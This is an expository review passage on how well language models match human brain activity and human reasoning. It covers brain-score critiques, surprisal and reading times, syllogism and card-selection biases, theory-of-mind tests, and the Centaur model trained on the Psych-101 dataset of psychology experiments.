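The ceilings are low. A model with a perfect score on the passages has a raw correlation of only 0.32 with the recordings, so it explains about a tenth of their variance.

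Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks did not correlate with how well models predicted brain activity. They concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, as a way of extracting meaning. Even models with random weights predicted brain activity well above chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the transformer's design is somewhat brain-like.

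In 2022, Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King recorded the brain activity of 102 people reading Dutch sentences and found that a network's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context. The same year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in nine people listening to a podcast, and used GPT-2's representation of each word to partly predict the brain activity just before that word. GPT-2's guesses also resembled people's. According to *A systematic evaluation of Dutch large language models' surprisal estimates*, the probabilities that GPT-2 and people gave to words correlated at 0.79, and their first choices agreed half the time.

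However, activity before a word doesn't prove that the brain is predicting it. Neighbouring words are related, so the brain's response to one word carries some information about the next. In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the analysis to the sound of the speech, even though sound can't make predictions.

### Sentences that drive or suppress the network

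In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues tried to control the brain's language network, much as Bashivan and colleagues had controlled neurons in V4. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a linear map from GPT-2's activity to the language network's average response. They then used the map to search about 1.8 million other sentences for those that should produce the strongest and weakest responses, and showed those sentences to new people.

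Sentences chosen to drive the network, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", produced responses about 86 percent stronger than ordinary sentences did. Those chosen to suppress it, such as "We were sitting on the couch", produced responses about 98 percent weaker. The network responded most to sentences that were somewhat odd in grammar or meaning, and less to very ordinary sentences and near-gibberish.

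This is stronger evidence than a score on existing recordings, because the model had to work for new sentences in new people. Every sentence had six words, so length can't explain the result. But the experiment controlled only the network's overall response, a single number per sentence, and a model could predict that number fairly well just from how unusual a sentence is.

### Surprisal and reading times

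The usual measure of how unexpected a word is, given the words before it, is its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

Take the beginning "He spread the warm bread with", and suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Extra reading time at 4 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 1/2 | 1 bit | 4 ms |
| jam | 1/8 | 3 bits | 12 ms |
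| socks | 1/1024 | 10 bits | 40 ms |

The 4-millisecond figure is only illustrative, but Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found in 2013 that reading time does rise roughly linearly with surprisal. Halving a word's probability therefore adds about the same delay whether the word was likely or unlikely. Some researchers have since argued that reading time follows probability itself, not its logarithm, though a large 2024 analysis by Cory Shain and colleagues supported the logarithmic relationship. *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal also predicts the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered the N400 in 1980 using sentences like the one about socks.

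For a time, better language models also gave better estimates of reading times, but the relation later reversed. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that among several families of transformers, the larger models predicted words better but fit reading times worse. They especially underestimated how long people spend on names. In the example above, a small model that gives a rare surname a probability of 1/1024 predicts a delay of 40 milliseconds. A larger model trained on thousands of documents containing the name might give it a probability of 1/4 and predict a delay of 8 milliseconds, although a reader who doesn't know the name still slows down.

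AlKhamissi and colleagues saw a similar change within single models during training. The models' fit to the reading times of 180 people improved at first but later declined. So people may well predict upcoming words, but a model trained on far more text than any person has read predicts different ones.

### What the brain scores had measured

In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues argued that the high scores of 2021 were largely an artefact. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller analysis.

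Their main objection is to how the earlier study separated training data from test data. Brain recordings change slowly, so responses a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly assigned individual sentences to the training or test set, so the fitted map might be tested on the third sentence of a passage after being trained on the second and fourth. A model can do well on such a test just by representing neighbouring sentences as similar.

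Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that had no information about words, only which passage a sentence belonged to and how close it was in time to the passage's other sentences. When the data were split randomly, the baseline predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT-2 or better. When whole passages were held out, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero.

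They then asked how much of GPT-2's remaining success came from simple features. With R² as the share of variance explained, the overlap is:

overlap = 1 − [R²(simple features and GPT-2) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT-2)

Suppose GPT-2 alone explains 10 percent of the variance, the simple features explain 9 percent and the two together explain 11 percent. GPT-2 then adds only 2 points to the simple features, so they account for 80 percent of what it explains. The actual results were:

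| Recordings | Overlap with the wordless baseline, random split | Overlap with simple features, whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Single sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For the single sentences and the stories, the simple features were position and the rate or number of words. For the passages, they also included fixed word vectors, which represent what words mean but not how they combine. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98 percent of what an untrained GPT-2 explained, so the untrained scores are poor evidence that the transformer's design is brain-like.

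The link between predicting the next word and predicting brain activity also disappeared when the comparison excluded fixed word vectors, which do both poorly. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted words better did not reliably predict brain activity better.

The critique has limits, most of which Hadidi and colleagues state themselves. These datasets are small, which puts a large model at a disadvantage because it has more weights to estimate. An overlap also doesn't show that position is the cause. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the meaning builds up, so a signal that looks like position may partly reflect comprehension. Only one of 28 studies that used other recordings had the random split. Larger studies with long natural stories also often find that models that predict words better predict brain activity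 better.

The noise ceilings are uncertain too. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated theirs by predicting each person's activity from that of a growing group of other people, then extrapolating from five or ten participants to an infinitely large group. Ceilings estimated from different people can also be too low, as Maier and colleagues found, and people's responses differ more in language areas than in sensory ones. If the true ceiling for the passages were 0.40 instead of 0.32, the perfect score would drop to 80 percent.

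### Stricter tests

In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf and Tuckute, used stricter methods. They held out whole topics or stories for testing, and checked that scores fell when the models received random strings of tokens instead of the text people had read. Holding out topics halved the trained models' raw scores on the passages. They concluded from five sets of recordings that no current model explains all the variance that could be explained, a considerable retreat from the 2021 result.

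AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models scored about half as well as trained ones. The best untrained transformers combined attention with information about each word's position, and AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the score to the way these models integrate context. But given the results of Hadidi and colleagues, the position information alone may account for most of the score.

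A study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues (*Nature Neuroscience*, November 2026) used multilingual models to predict the language network's responses in speakers of 21 languages, according to Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026). Mappings from the models to brain responses that were fitted on some languages also predicted responses to others without further training. These results are harder to explain by features of one dataset. Since the languages differ in sounds, words and grammar, the models and the brain probably share something about meaning.

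### Prediction or abstraction?

The middle layers of a transformer usually match the brain best, even though the last layer is the best at predicting the next word. If brains and language models were alike because both predict the next word, the last layer should match best. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* used this mismatch to argue that prediction matters only because it forces a model to learn generally useful features of language.

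Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested this idea with a measure called intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. A wire bent into a spiral occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it. A layer with a high intrinsic dimension represents text in many independent ways. Earlier work had found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where models build abstract features of grammar and meaning.

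Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner. Across the layers of six language models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.88 with how well it predicted their brain activity. The correlation for surprisal, which is lower when a model predicts words better, was −0.63. Cheng and colleagues then combined the data from language and speech models and put both measures into one statistical model. Surprisal no longer had any effect on the fMRI scores. In electrode recordings from nine other people, it still had an effect, about a quarter as large as that of intrinsic dimension.

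These results count against next-word prediction as a direct explanation. They are weaker evidence for abstraction, because more varied activity may raise a brain score by itself, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had happened with the grid-cell networks. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to predict brain activity, which raised both the models' intrinsic dimension and the amount of information they held about meaning. The added information about meaning favours their account, but the higher dimension fits either explanation.

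*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to become less like the brain while keeping their general ability to model text. Control models received similar training that preserved their likeness to the brain. The less brain-like models did worse on tests of linguistic knowledge. This suggests that the brain score reflects something useful, though the training may simply have removed linguistic information needed both for the tests and for predicting brain activity.

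### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and a model that ignored word order could not tell them apart. Most brain recordings don't test whether a model uses word order, because natural passages with different meanings also use different words. In 2024 *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* concluded that language models predict brain activity mainly because of the meanings of individual words. But that study used brain recordings for such passages, and Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate account for so much of the variance in those recordings that they can't separate word meaning from grammar.

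Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, designed sentences for the purpose. (James Fodor is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) Thirty people read 108 sentences in a scanner, four times each. The sentences formed six groups with largely shared vocabulary. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Using representational similarity analysis, the researchers compared each model with the language network and with similarity ratings from 502 other people. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs within groups:

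| Model | With the language network | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Word vectors sorted by role (who acted, on what, and so on) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The numbers are negative because the first two models treat sentences with swapped roles as similar, whereas the brain's responses to them are relatively different. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which share few words, the transformers did about as well as the model that sorts words by role, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference.

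The researchers had publicly registered their prediction of how the word average, transformers and role-based model would rank. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, notes one small departure from the plan, a lower threshold for attention that added one participant. More seriously, people's own ratings of these sentence pairs barely correlated with the brain data. Fodor and colleagues point out that the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But if human judgements of meaning can't predict the brain data, a model's failure to do so may be weak evidence of whether it represents meaning as people do. Even the best model's correlation with the brain data was only 0.07.

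When asked to rate the pairs, GPT-4 gave answers that correlated at 0.84 with people's, better than any model in the table, so the study does not show that language models misunderstand such sentences. The role-based model even relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* similarly found that the overall representations in several models reflected a sentence's grammatical form more than who did what, but some attention heads tracked the roles reliably. A model can therefore have information about who did what and use it correctly without organising its representations as the brain does.

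### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, the ability to use language to understand and act in the world. Choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" takes formal competence. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", grammar allows "it" to mean either object, and working out that "it" means the suitcase takes functional competence, in this case knowledge of how things fit together. This distinction helps to explain what a match with the language network means.

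The distinction between formal and functional competence is based on the brain areas each uses. Formal competence depends on the language network, while functional competence also draws on areas for reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the world. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but were unreliable at functional competence.

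AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked formal and functional competence in eight sizes of a model called Pythia, at 34 points from no training to about 300 billion tokens. Brain scores rose sharply after about 128 million tokens, peaked at around 8 billion and then stayed flat. Formal competence levelled off at roughly the same stage, but functional competence kept growing. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that models began to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right at about 10 billion tokens, as they acquired formal competence. This change didn't coincide with learning arithmetic.

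In the Pythia models, better next-word prediction went with higher brain scores only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. This may be why studies that include very weak models find a relation and studies of stronger ones often don't. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the models as outgrowing the language network, and found that larger models had no clear advantage when the comparison used the same number of units from each model.

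By contrast, Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the general ability of 36 language models and their brain alignment. But the brain data came from people looking at photographs, and the study used a similarity measure that gave random text about the same score as real text in AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a similar division inside language models. They adapted the test used to locate the language network in people and applied it to 18 models, picking out the units that responded more to sentences than to made-up words. Disabling these units badly impaired the models' language, while disabling the same number of random units did not. This resembles aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The parallel would be complete only if the damaged models could still reason well, which is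 hard to test because they receive problems and give answers in words. The researchers found specialised units for reasoning and social understanding in some models but not in others.

The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better than the claim that models lack functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues expected that models would need more than next-word prediction, or separate modules like the brain's, to acquire it. Some later networks have separate expert parts, but much of the progress in reasoning came from a change in training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. Companies now routinely train their models this way, and current models reason far better than those of 2023.

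A perfect model of the language network would therefore be far from a human-level system, since the network does not do most of what people use language for. But a system might still learn to reason from language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that language models start with no grasp of what speakers imply and acquire it from text, although many researchers had considered it a prerequisite for learning language. The evidence from aphasia doesn't rule this out, because most people in those studies had decades of normal language before their injury and may have used it to learn the skills they kept.

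## Reasoning and understanding other minds since 2022

In people, reasoning and understanding what others think draw on brain areas outside the language network. Language models are not built with counterparts to these areas, so it was an open question whether they could do either, and whether they would do it the way people do. Since 2022 researchers have given models psychology experiments designed for people and studied their mistakes as well as their scores.

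### Believable conclusions

Consider this argument:

- All diamonds are gems.
- Some gems are transparent.
- Therefore some diamonds are transparent.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The transparent gems might all be emeralds, in which case both premises would hold even if every diamond were opaque. An argument is valid only if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. People often judge an argument's validity by whether they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time. This belief bias is one of several content effects, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how well people handle its logic.

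The diamond argument comes from Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, who wrote new arguments so that models could not have met them in training. They later gave the same ones to more than 600 people. The models and the people were both more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. The study's statistical tables imply these scores for three models of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent:

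| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

The models also resembled people on individual problems. Arguments that people found easy tended to be easy for the models, and the models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly.

### Which cards to turn over

Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, is harder. In one version, a parent wants to check that children who are playing games have finished their homework. Each card shows a child's activity on one side and the status of their homework on the other. The visible sides read "playing video games", "eating dinner", "homework is done" and "homework is not done". Only a child who is playing with unfinished homework breaks the rule, so the parent should turn over "playing video games" and "homework is not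 done". The "homework is done" card can't reveal a violation, whatever is on its back.

The same logic applies to the rule that a card with a plural word must have a positive emotion on the other side. If the cards are "crises", "dog", "happiness" and "anxiety", the correct choice is "crises" and "anxiety", but many people choose "crises" and "happiness", the two that match the words of the rule.

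Most participants in the study by Lampinen and colleagues did no better on either kind of rule than the 17 percent expected from picking two cards at random. The slowest 15 percent of participants did best, with about 38 percent correct on realistic rules and 16 percent on arbitrary ones. The large models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better with realistic rules. They made different errors, choosing the matching pair less often than people did and more often choosing a card like "dog", to which the rule doesn't apply. The details depended on how the researchers scored the answers. When they simply took the most probable answer, PaLM 2-L got over 75 percent right even on arbitrary rules.

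The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), offers two explanations for the shared bias. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or the bias may be useful, because most of what people encounter and models read is believable, so believability is a reasonable guide to the right answer. The second explanation would be more interesting for psychology because it would suggest why people have the bias. Some evolutionary psychologists think people reason better about realistic rules because they evolved a mechanism for social reasoning. The models show a similar advantage without having evolved, but if they learned it by copying people, the result doesn't explain where people got it.

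A 2025 study by Geonhee Kim and colleagues, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), offers some evidence about how the bias arises inside a model. They traced how models solve such arguments and found a circuit that suppresses the term shared by the premises ("gems" in the example) and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. Other attention heads, which carry beliefs about the world, interfere with this circuit. A model can therefore have a general procedure for logic and still give a biased answer.

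### Do newer models still make human mistakes?

Reasoning models, which companies train to write out long chains of working before they answer, have nearly eliminated belief bias in some cases. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. These are four of their results, with a calculated score for comparison:

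| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| A model that always answers "invalid" | 78% | 26% |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. Half of the arguments used made-up words, and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. Most of the "conflict" cases were so valid arguments with unbelievable or meaningless conclusions. A model that is merely reluctant to call anything valid will therefore seem to have a belief bias. The Qwen model accepted only 43 percent of the valid arguments, so its gap may have little to do with belief. The near-perfect scores at the top of the table aren't affected.

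Models keep more of the human pattern on the card task. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared rules about duties, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood, with arbitrary rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 100 percent right on duties and 70 percent on arbitrary rules, and Qwen3 32B got 99 and 60 percent. Fewer than 10 percent of people usually solve the arbitrary version. These reasoning models were far more accurate than people, but they also did better on the rules that people find easier. Unlike people, they didn't consistently favour the cards named in the rule when they got an arbitrary rule wrong. All the models tested were open ones from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may no longer show a gap between the two kinds of rule.

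*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 30 problems and found no evidence that the reasoning models were less biased. The answers mostly moved in the opposite direction to the human bias, as if the models were overcorrecting. The exception was anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. A score that records only the size of a bias, not its direction, would make the models look more human than they are.

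The models' strengths are also uneven. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models that reasoned for longer did as well as or better than a group of 50 people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but not at deciding what evidence to collect. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models matched people on simple control questions about "if" sentences, but did much worse when the answer depended on what a speaker would mean by the sentence.

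The best networks no longer show some human biases. This is progress toward a human-level system, but it makes them worse models of human reasoning. Training a network on people's choices can make it err more like people again, whereas training it on problems with checkable answers rewards it for avoiding those errors.

### False beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Its best-known test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The question is where John will look for the cat. To answer correctly that he will look in the basket, a child has to set aside their own knowledge of where the cat is. Children usually begin to pass at around four. In another version, which uses a misleading container,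 Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what she thinks is inside.

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed both kinds of test about as well as nine-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it got all eight variants right, including controls in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe this as comparable to six-year-olds in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

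Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had meanwhile made small changes to Kosinski's original stories. In the unchanged popcorn story, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent as Sam's belief, which is correct. It hardly changed its answer when the story did:

| Change | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
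| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The box | The basket (99%) |

Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. The exact text of the story also affected GPT-3.5's answers. With the transparent bag, it continued "She loves eating" with "popcorn", but when the story contained an accidental extra space, it continued with "chocolate".

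It's less clear that the failures concern beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step. They concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. A model could lack this piece of common sense and still have a good grasp of beliefs.

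### Hints, irony and faux pas

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that most work on theory of mind in machines relied on false-belief tests. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a wider set and compared three models with 1,907 people across all their experiments. The hinting test, for example, asks what a person means by an indirect request, as when a friend beside a closed window remarks that it is hot. The "strange stories" involve lies, misdirection and the like. Compared with people, the models did as follows:

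| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Hints | Better | Equal | Worse |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | Equal | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The faux pas results were misleading in both directions. In one story, Lisa visits Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and calls the curtains horrible. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. The GPT models usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It had apparently drawn the inference but did not state it in response to the original question, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements.

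Llama 2 had the opposite problem. The correct answer in the original test is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model can get full marks by giving that answer every time. The researchers wrote new stories, some of which implied that the speaker did know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but Llama 2 did not distinguish these stories from neutral ones. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

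Later models have done well on other social tests. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81 percent on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

### Reporting a belief and acting on it

People use their understanding of what someone else believes to predict what that person will do, or to decide what to do themselves, but they rarely have to state it. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues tested whether language models can apply this kind of understanding as well as state it, using a set of short stories called SimpleToM. In one story, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. The models were asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report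 it, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. Most models answered the question about knowledge correctly, but they often failed to use that answer to predict the behaviour and did even worse at judging it.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) required models to act, in a game where the player had to persuade someone to change a decision. The player had to find out what that person knew and wanted, then choose what to reveal. People did better than o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but o1-preview did better than people when the game supplied the other person's knowledge and preferences. The model apparently had trouble finding out about the other person rather than planning. This resembles the finding that models reason well from evidence but are weaker at deciding what to collect. Both o1-preview and the SimpleToM models date from 2024, so these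 results may no longer describe the best systems.

### What a passed test shows

Kosinski argued that psychologists who consider false-belief tests valid should accept that the language models that pass them have theory of mind. If they reject that conclusion, he argued, they should stop using the tests on children.

Ullman answers that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and not for another. Unlike a child who passes a false-belief test, a model may have read hundreds of papers about such tests. New stories, such as those used by Kosinski and by Strachan and colleagues, rule out memorised answers, but a model could still have memorised the plot. It could also have learned the shortcut of naming the place where the object isn't, which would explain GPT-3.5's answer about Mark.

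Defenders of the models can reply that tests of humans are open to the same doubts. A child might pass by learning that people look for things where they left them, without any idea of belief. When Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on changes like Ullman's, the people failed on half of them. This casts serious doubt on the assumption that anyone with theory of mind would find the changes trivial, so a model's failure on them doesn't show that it lacks theory of mind.

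But the reply doesn't show that a model that passes the test uses the same mechanism as people. Psychologists trust the test in children partly because children who pass it also change in other ways, such as getting better at lying. Models tested on SimpleToM didn't reliably answer questions about a person's behaviour correctly, even when they were right about what that person knew. The task may also place different demands on a model than on a person. Strachan and colleagues point out that the hard part for people is suppressing their own view of where the object is, and a model without a point of view may have nothing to suppress.

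Hu and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from not saying whether a model should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. Testing whether the computations match requires looking inside the model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, by intervening on its internal activity. They found attention heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. They found the same pattern for stories about out-of-date photographs, which involve no one's beliefs, and for problems without natural language about whether two names refer to the same stored value.

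People can also reason about outdated photographs, but in 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that a brain area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. The model's method therefore seems more general than the human one, although Sahin and colleagues do not settle whether it also has steps specific to beliefs.

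## Single models of many tasks and many brain areas, 2025 and 2026

Most networks described so far model one function, such as recognising objects or following a voice. Theories in psychology are often just as narrow. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. In 1990 the AI pioneer Allen Newell called for unified theories of cognition, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers built single networks with some of that breadth. One predicts people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, and another predicts activity across the whole brain while people watch films or listen to stories. Unlike task-optimised networks, both were trained directly on human data, so it is less surprising that they fit such data well and less clear what the fit explains.

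### Centaur and Psych-101

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented a model called Centaur. A foundation model is a large network, already trained on a great deal of data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

The researchers first collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They converted each experiment into text, with one document per person's session containing the instructions, what the person saw, and every choice and its outcome. In one experiment, people learned which trees grow best in two gardens. Each line of the transcript describes a tree, records which key the person pressed to accept or reject it, and gives the points earned. The collection, called Psych-101, consists mostly of experiments on learning and decision-making. It leaves out experiments that are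 hard to put into words, and most of the participants come from rich Western countries.

Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on the new data. They kept the original weights fixed and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the input to the layer, Y its output and W the original table of weights. L₁ and L₂ are the new weights, and α sets how much they affect the output. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and L₂ expands these to the size of the output, so few new weights have to be learned. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. Across the whole model, the new weights came to 0.15 percent of the original number.

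Training penalized only errors in predicting people's choices, not the rest of the text. The model went through the data once, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. Further passes made it fit the training data too closely.

### Tests on new people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10 percent. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood:

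NLL = −ln P(the choice the person made)

A lower score is better. Guessing evenly between two options gives 0.69, and giving the person's actual choice a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for a particular kind of task. The average scores were:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
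| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the choice the person made, a modest gain over the specialised models' 0.57.

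The test with a new story used the two-step task, a well-known experiment. In the usual version, a person picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet, and then looks for treasure there. If a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the person finds treasure, someone who repeats rewarded choices will pick the same ship again, while someone who uses a model of the task will pick the other ship, because that ship is more likely to reach the planet where the treasure was. Psych-101, Centaur's training data, contains the spaceship version. Centaur also predicted people's choices in a version with magic carpets, which was not in the training data.

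For the new structure, the researchers used a task with three options, whereas the most similar tasks in Psych-101 had two. The specialised model scored poorly, at 0.98, partly because they fitted it to a two-option task and then tested it on one with three.

The new domain was logical reasoning, with problems based on the American law school admission test. Centaur improved on Llama, but if the problems had that test's usual five options, giving each option equal probability would score 1.61. The result therefore shows that training on other experiments helped, but not that Centaur predicts human reasoning well. Centaur also predicted behaviour in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, more consistently than the models without fine-tuning did.

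Centaur's uncertainty also helped to predict how long people took to respond, though it had not been trained on response times. People usually take longer when several responses seem about equally likely. A statistical model explained 87 percent of the variance in nearly four million response times when it used Centaur's uncertainty, compared with 77 percent when it used the specialised models' and 75 percent when it used Llama's. These figures include variance explained by general differences between people, which the statistical model fitted separately.

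Binz and colleagues also simulated experiments with Centaur, giving it its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In the two-step task, some runs repeated rewarded choices, others used a model of the task and others mixed the two, as people do. In four economic games, participants predicted the moves of either human players or an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human players' moves correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial player's 35 percent of the time. People had also found the artificial player harder to predict. The 64 percent is Centaur's accuracy in these games only, not its accuracy at predicting human choices in general.

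The researchers also tested whether training on behaviour made Centaur's internal activity more like the brain's. Centaur's activity predicted the fMRI recordings of 94 people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. For five people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only about 0.007 on average, and the improvement was not significant at any single layer.

### Predicting a choice is easier than making one

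A model can predict choices well without behaving like a person, because much of its accuracy can come from the earlier choices in its input. For example, a person might choose the left of two slot machines 50 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and then choose the right one 50 times. A model that gives a 95 percent probability to whatever the person chose last time will make 98 good predictions and one bad one. Its average log loss will be about 0.08, which is excellent (0 is perfect), but its predictions don't depend on the payouts. If it plays by itself, it will switch machines about once in every 20 turns, whether or not the machine is paying.

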